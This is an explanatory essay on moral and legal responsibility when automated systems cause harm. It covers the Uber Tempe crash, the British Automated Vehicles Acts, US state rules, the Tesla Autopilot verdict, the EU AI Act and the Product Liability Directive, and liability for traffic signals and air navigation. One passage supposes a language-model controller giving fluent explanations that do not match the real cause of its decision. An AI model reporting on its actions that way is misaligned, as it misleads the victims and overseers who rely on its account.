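If the patient's family demands to know who is responsible, the duty manager is the easiest person to name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technological system, despite having had little control over it.

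The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of the idea. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to supervise the car.

US accident investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. When it identified an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

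But Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's idea therefore explains who took the criminal blame better than it describes Vasquez's control over the car.

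Mecacci and colleagues argue that people are less blameworthy if they had no fair opportunity to meet their obligations, such as drivers who have to monitor automation but cannot sustain the necessary attention. That excuse is weaker for Vasquez because she was looking at her phone. It would be much stronger for an operator who was watching the road and still reacted too late, or for a duty manager who never received an alarm. Uber could have reduced the risk by keeping the second crew member and checking its recordings of operators more often, so blaming Vasquez alone would teach other companies very little.

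### Could the controller be to blame?

Blaming the AI controller would spare the duty manager, and some philosophers think machines can be moral agents. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and adapts. They call such a system accountable but not responsible, and think it should be modified or removed if it behaves badly. Christian List tentatively argued in 2021 that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents, as companies can. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for giving machines purely legal responsibility, which would avoid the question of whether they have minds.

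The comparison with companies is the best of these arguments, because people blame a company even when they can't identify a guilty employee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote a description of organisations as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". Yet a company can pay compensation, and its directors can apologise and change how it works. The signal controller has no money and cannot understand why the family is angry. Retraining it may prevent another death, but that is no more a punishment than replacing a faulty detector would be.

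*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) examines whether anger at an AI system is ever fitting, given that anger at a car for breaking down is not. A controller built on a language model complicates the comparison because it could fluently explain a red light and even apologize for it. But the explanation might not match what caused the decision, and words alone would not show that the software understood or cared about any resulting loss. The case against blaming the controllers used at junctions today is much stronger. Porter and colleagues' objection that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise also counts against giving it moral duties.

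A supplier that could blame its controller would also have less reason to test it, and the family would receive only an apology from a machine. More capable AI might one day deserve some blame, but that would not excuse the people who gave it control of a junction without proper safeguards.

Engineers will still say that the controller is "responsible for" ambulance priority. This is harmless if it means only that the controller has that function, as a smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke. It becomes misleading when a contract or an accident report names only the controller as responsible. For each function, the city should also name the person who checks that the controller performs it and the person who must answer to a victim's family if it fails.

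## How the law divides responsibility

A court can award compensation without deciding who is morally to blame. Legislators can make an insurer pay when nobody was careless, or hold a company responsible for software behavior that its engineers did not expect. Legal systems are easier to compare if we ask of each who counts as the driver or operator, who pays the victim first, who can recover that money from someone else, and who faces penalties. The answers are clearest for automated vehicles because several countries have passed laws specifically for them. Claims about traffic signals and airspace software depend mostly on older rules about public bodies and defective products.

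### British insurers pay first

In Great Britain, the insurer pays when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. This rule, in section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, came into force on 21 April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp. An injured person has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was negligent or find the fault in the software.

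Suppose a driverless car injures a pedestrian who stepped out without looking. A court values the injuries at £100,000 and finds the pedestrian 25 per cent responsible, so the insurer pays £75,000. The insurer can then claim from anyone else liable to the pedestrian, such as a company that supplied defective software, but the insurer bears the cost of that dispute and the risk of losing it. If the car's owner had ignored an update they knew was critical to safety, the pedestrian would still get the £75,000, and the insurer could recover it from the owner as far as the policy allowed.

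The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. It covers death, injury and property damage, but not lost time. A vehicle is "driving itself" only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.

### A developer and an operator for each driverless car

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps the insurer's duty to pay and also makes certain companies answerable to the government. Every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", presumably its developer or manufacturer, which has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If no one in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

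A person who sits in the driving seat while the software drives is the "user-in-charge". They commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. This immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so within the time allowed. Even then, they remain immune for an offence that results from the car's failure to handle the missed handover safely.

The government will be able to order a company to correct a fault, fine it, or make it compensate road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". It cannot sanction the developer for a traffic offence that was wholly due to the operator's breach of its licensing rules. Because the breach must be the whole cause, the developer could still face a penalty in a case like the Austin school bus, where a remote worker gave a wrong answer and the software acted on it.

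The Act also makes it a crime to use a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control, unless an authorised self-driving feature is on and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds what it must provide, and the individual it nominated to be responsible for that information may also be guilty. The maximum sentence for these information offences is five years, or 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about.

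Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2026 the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked Part 1, which covers authorisation and licensing, as prospective. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments on the draft statement. The full set of regulations is due in late 2027.

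Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, but the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect on that date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Companies can also apply to run pilots. Under the government's guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, a successful applicant's vehicle may be listed under the 2018 Act. Its insurer would then have to pay first, even if the rest of the new system is not yet in force.

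### London's supervised robotaxis

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reported that 15 supervised vehicles had safety authorisation. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Transport for London (TfL) licensed them as private hire vehicles. The driver must therefore be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey.

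Somebody injured by one of these cars may be unable to use the insurer rule. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the rule would appear not to apply when a safety driver is present, although this depends on how the vehicle operates and what the driver has to do. The rule seems unlikely to apply, because a driver who must be ready to intervene has to monitor the car. The injured person would then have to prove negligence or a defect.

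If a self-driving car travelling at 30 miles an hour swerves towards a cyclist one second before impact, a safety driver who needs a second and a half to react cannot prevent the crash and has probably not been negligent. The cyclist would have to claim against Wayve, Uber or the car's manufacturer, and would need the software records to prove fault. If the government had listed the same car and it had been driving without a supervisor, its insurer would have had to pay without proof of fault. A safety driver can therefore make compensation harder to get, even while making a crash less likely.

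Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* lists the records that would decide such a claim, including those showing whether the system was on, what its sensors detected, whether it asked the driver to take over, and whether its software was up to date. When the 2018 Act was new, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills pointed out that the Act had no rules on recording such data or on access to it, whereas Germany required a "black box". The 2024 Act will let the government require companies to share data. Its examples of recipients include insurers and public authorities, but not injured people.

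Transport for London (TfL) also has less control over driverless services than over ordinary taxis. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants the permits and TfL can only give or refuse consent. The committee wants TfL to have the licensing power. According to Popa, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September.

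### Who counts as the operator in three American states

Centrum.cz reports that in Texas, the vehicle's owner or the holder of the state authorisation is responsible for traffic offences committed while the automated system is driving. The rule identifies an operator only for traffic law, so an injured person still has to show that someone was negligent or that a product was defective.

Florida treats the automated driving system itself as the operator. Software has no money, so this rule does not identify anyone who can pay. Legal Reader lists the insurance that the state requires, including $1 million of liability cover and personal injury protection, which pays some medical costs regardless of fault. It also notes that a crash could result from a bad sensor, flawed software, inadequate testing or poor maintenance, and that a different company might be responsible for each, so the victim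 has to work out which one to hold responsible.

California defines the operator as the person in the driving seat or, if there is none, whoever causes the technology to engage. Police nevertheless had trouble ticketing driverless cars for moving offences, because their procedure relied on a driver to receive the ticket. In San Bruno, officers stopped a robotaxi after an illegal U-turn and spoke to a company representative through the car's loudspeaker, but could not issue a ticket.

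Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to write a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The manufacturer must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there was a danger of injury. The notice gives the department a record on which to base restrictions or the suspension of a permit, but it is not a fine or a finding of guilt.

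That threat is probably more effective than fines. Waymo's cars collected 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, which cost about $65,000, or $110 each, according to Interia, a Polish news site. On 11 November 2026 the department banned Waymo from California's freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered a construction zone. According to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults, and the company has suspended freeway driving across the country.

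### Blocked emergency routes in Austin

Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews after a shooting in Austin that began shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026. The FBI counted three dead and 15 injured, while Interia reports four deaths. One empty car blocked an ambulance on Nueces Street, and between 2:10 and 2:30 firefighters reported the others around Guadalupe and West 6th streets.

Under the Texas rule, the owner or authorisation holder would answer for any traffic offence. Compensation for a patient harmed by the delay would be much harder to obtain. According to Centrum.cz, such a claim would depend on proving a specific causal link between the car's behaviour and the harm.

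Suppose that 60 out of 100 patients with a certain wound survive if the ambulance is on time, and 50 survive if it is four minutes late. Of the 50 who die after a late arrival, 40 would have died anyway. The chance that the delay killed any one of them is therefore 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, well below the "more likely than not" standard that courts usually require. Texas courts also don't compensate patients merely for losing a chance of survival. A company could therefore contribute to ten extra deaths in 100 such cases without any family being able to prove its claim.

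Penalties for obstruction avoid this difficulty because they don't require proof of injury. California now requires a company to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to move its cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an order. Similar duties in Austin would have given crews a deadline to enforce while the street was still blocked. But police there had to drive one car away by hand, and a deadline would help only if the company could move its cars remotely or by software.

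### How the jury divided the Tesla verdict

The best-known American verdict on driving software concerned a system that still needed a human driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

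In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses of Angulo and the Benavides family at $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which made up more than four-fifths of the company's total of nearly $243 million.

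Tesla argued that an agreement made before the trial limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million, for a total of $170 million. The plaintiffs replied that the limit was three times all the compensatory damages, or $387 million, and so would not reduce the punitive damages.

The federal trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal, as it had said it would. Even if the verdict stands, it does not make Tesla liable whenever Autopilot is on. Another jury could divide the fault differently, and this one still assigned more of it to McGee, the driver, than to Tesla.

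The plaintiffs almost didn't get some of the most important evidence in the case. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a file of crash data within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla said it could not find the file, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received it. Tesla denied hiding anything. A family that could not afford such an expert would probably have gone to trial without the file.

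### European duties before and after a crash

EU law lets each country decide who counts as a vehicle's driver. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for road injuries without proof of fault, whether a person or software was driving, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. Two EU laws matter more for infrastructure.

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before anything goes wrong. It treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing road traffic. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention railway dispatching or airspace planning. The developer, or "provider", must assess the risks, document the system, and design it to record events automatically and allow human oversight. The authority that uses it, or "deployer", must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A city that substantially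 modifies a high-risk controller can become its provider and take on the heavier duties.

The Act leaves room to argue about whether a learned signal controller is a safety component. Its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, which seems to fit software that decides when a crossing phase ends. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without. A camera that warns of a person in the road fits that description better than the controller does, so a supplier could argue that its controller is not high-risk.

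The Act gives people at the junction few rights of their own. It requires many public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Both provisions exclude critical infrastructure such as road traffic. Companies that break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

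The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and the member states negotiated in 2026, moves the start date for traffic systems to 2 December 2027.

The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injuries caused by defective products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injury from a defect without proof of negligence. The manufacturer is also liable if the product was safe when sold but became defective through a later update under the manufacturer's control.

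The directive gives claimants unusual help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to disprove this. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is at least likely.

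The table compares the rules for vehicles.

| System | Driver or operator | Who pays the victim first | Who may bear the cost later | Who faces penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, car driving itself | Software drives; companies will oversee it | Insurer, without proof of fault | Anyone else liable, such as the developer | Developer or licensed operator, once the rules start |
| London, supervised taxi | Licensed driver | Driver's insurer, if the driver was negligent | Developer or manufacturer, if at fault | Mainly the driver |
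| Texas | Owner or authorisation holder, for traffic law | Whoever the victim proves liable, usually through insurance | Others who share the fault | Owner or authorisation holder |
| Florida | The automated system | Injury protection for some costs, then whoever is at fault | Each party at fault, for its own share | Unclear from the definition of operator |
| California | Whoever engages the system | Whoever the victim proves liable, usually through insurance | Others who share the fault | Manufacturer, through its permit |
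| Germany | Depends on the type of automation | Keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Manufacturer, for a defect | Depends on whose duty was broken |

### When the controller belongs to a public authority

None of the vehicle rules makes an insurer pay automatically for harm caused by a bad traffic signal. A person injured as a result usually has to sue the authority that runs the junction, the company that supplied the controller, or both.

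English councils have duties to keep traffic moving and promote road safety, but a breach rarely gives an injured person a right to damages. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver came over the crest of a hill, braked hard and skidded into a bus. She argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road. The House of Lords rejected her claim, because the council had not created the danger and its general safety duty gave her no right to sue.

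A council is more likely to be liable for making a road more dangerous than for failing to make it safer. If it never buys a system that detects slow walkers, a pedestrian who could have benefited will probably have no claim. If it installs an update that gives drivers a green light while people are still crossing, it has created the danger and could be liable for negligence. This gives councils a slightly awkward incentive to leave a mediocre old signal alone, since trying to improve it may carry more legal risk.

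In American states, people cannot sue the government without its consent. Most states have given partial consent, but many still protect decisions that involve judgement about policy or budgets. A city's choice of which junctions get a new controller is likely to be protected, while failing to repair a signal that it knows is broken usually has much less protection.

Contracts then determine how much of the compensation the city has to pay itself. Suppose a city pays a supplier €200,000 a year under a contract that limits the supplier's liability to 150 per cent of the annual fee. If a faulty update costs the city €2 million in compensation, the city can recover at most €300,000 under the contract and has to cover the other €1.7 million. The limit does not bind the victim, who did not sign the contract and may still be able to sue the supplier directly.

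A city can also use the contract to settle questions that would be expensive to argue about after a crash. It can require the supplier to test each update against the junction's real timings, get a named engineer's approval before installation, and hand over logs in a readable form. The log requirement is especially useful where several bodies share the work, as in Tees Valley, because a claimant could easily ask the wrong one for the records.

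### Liability for air navigation

In the United States, people can sue the federal government for an air traffic controller's negligence. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. In December 2025, the government accepted liability for the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport that killed 67 people, admitting failures by Army pilots and an air traffic controller.

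The same law protects decisions that involve policy judgement. The choice to adopt a planning tool such as SMART would probably be protected, while a controller's failure to warn a pilot would not. A passenger injured after a bad recommendation would therefore have a stronger claim if they identified a specific mistake by a person than if they challenged the decision to use the software. The supplier might also have a defence if it built the tool to reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about.

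A state may remain liable for work it has left to another organisation. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, killing 71 people, while the Swiss company Skyguide was controlling that airspace. A court in Konstanz held in 2006 that Germany was liable for Skyguide's errors, because air traffic control was a state task and Germany had not validly transferred it. The reasoning suggests that a government could not avoid liability merely by buying its planning software from a private company.

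### One faulty update in Texas and the EU

In a hypothetical case, a supplier releases an update that removes the all-red period at a city's junctions, cutting the clearance from 6 seconds to 3. The update reaches the junctions one by one, at a steady rate, between 02:00 and 14:00. At 07:00 a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour enters an updated junction at the very end of amber. It needs about two seconds to cross, but the other street turns green at once, and the car hits a motorcyclist who has just pulled away. The conflict monitor does not react, because the two streets never had a green light at the same time.

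The motorcyclist's lawyer can test the signal that afternoon and find the short clearance. This proves that the faulty update had been installed by then, but not that it had been installed by 07:00. If nobody recorded the order of installation, the chance that this junction had already been updated is 5/12, or 42 per cent. On that evidence alone, the claim fails a "more likely than not" test, even though the update may well have caused the crash. A log entry for the installation or a dashcam recording of the lights could settle the matter.

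The Texas Tort Claims Act also generally bars claims over a malfunctioning traffic signal unless the authority failed to correct it within a reasonable time after notice. The city can say it had no notice, since the update was at most five hours old. If a bus driver had reported a near miss at 04:00, the motorcyclist might have a case, but would need the city's call records to prove it received the report. Even if the claim succeeds, Texas limits damages against a city to $250,000 per person, which may not cover treatment for a serious injury.

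The limit does not apply to the supplier, but the motorcyclist would have to prove that the supplier was negligent or that its product was defective. American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. If the controller had already overwritten its records in normal operation, the loss would usually weaken the motorcyclist's case. Texas judges generally let a jury assume that missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it only if that party did so deliberately. They make a narrow exception when a party's negligence leaves the other side without a meaningful case.

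In an EU country that has adopted the new product rules, the motorcyclist could sue the supplier without proving negligence. The afternoon test should be enough to make the claim plausible, so the court could order the supplier to disclose its installation records. If the supplier had the records and refused, the court would presume the product was defective, whereas in Texas the missing evidence would usually count against the motorcyclist.

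The claim could still fail in several ways. If the controller entered service before 9 December 2026, the older product rules may apply unless the update was a substantial modification. If a city engineer had typed in the short clearance, the supplier could argue that its software worked as configured. The disclosure rule covers evidence that the defendant holds, so a motorcyclist who sued only the supplier would gain little from it if the city had kept the only log and then lost it.

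National law might allow the motorcyclist to claim compensation from the city itself. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an authority in North Rhine-Westphalia owed compensation, even without proof of fault, after its signals showed green to conflicting traffic at the same time. In this crash, the greens came one after the other with too little time between them, so the motorcyclist would have to persuade a court to extend that ruling.

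Even the AI Act's logging duty, once it applies, may not preserve the evidence long enough. It requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while the product rules allow three years to bring a claim. A motorcyclist who spent seven months in hospital could begin a claim well within the deadline and find that the city had lawfully deleted the record of the update. Cities could prevent this by keeping logs for at least as long as people can sue, or by saving them automatically after every reported crash.

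Records kept by someone other than the city or the supplier would also help. Washington DC plans to install roadside sensors at two busy junctions from January 2027 to track automated vehicles independently of the companies that run them (Thorpe, 2026, *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs*). If such a sensor also recorded the colour of the lights, an injured person could prove what the signal showed without relying on the organisations they were suing.
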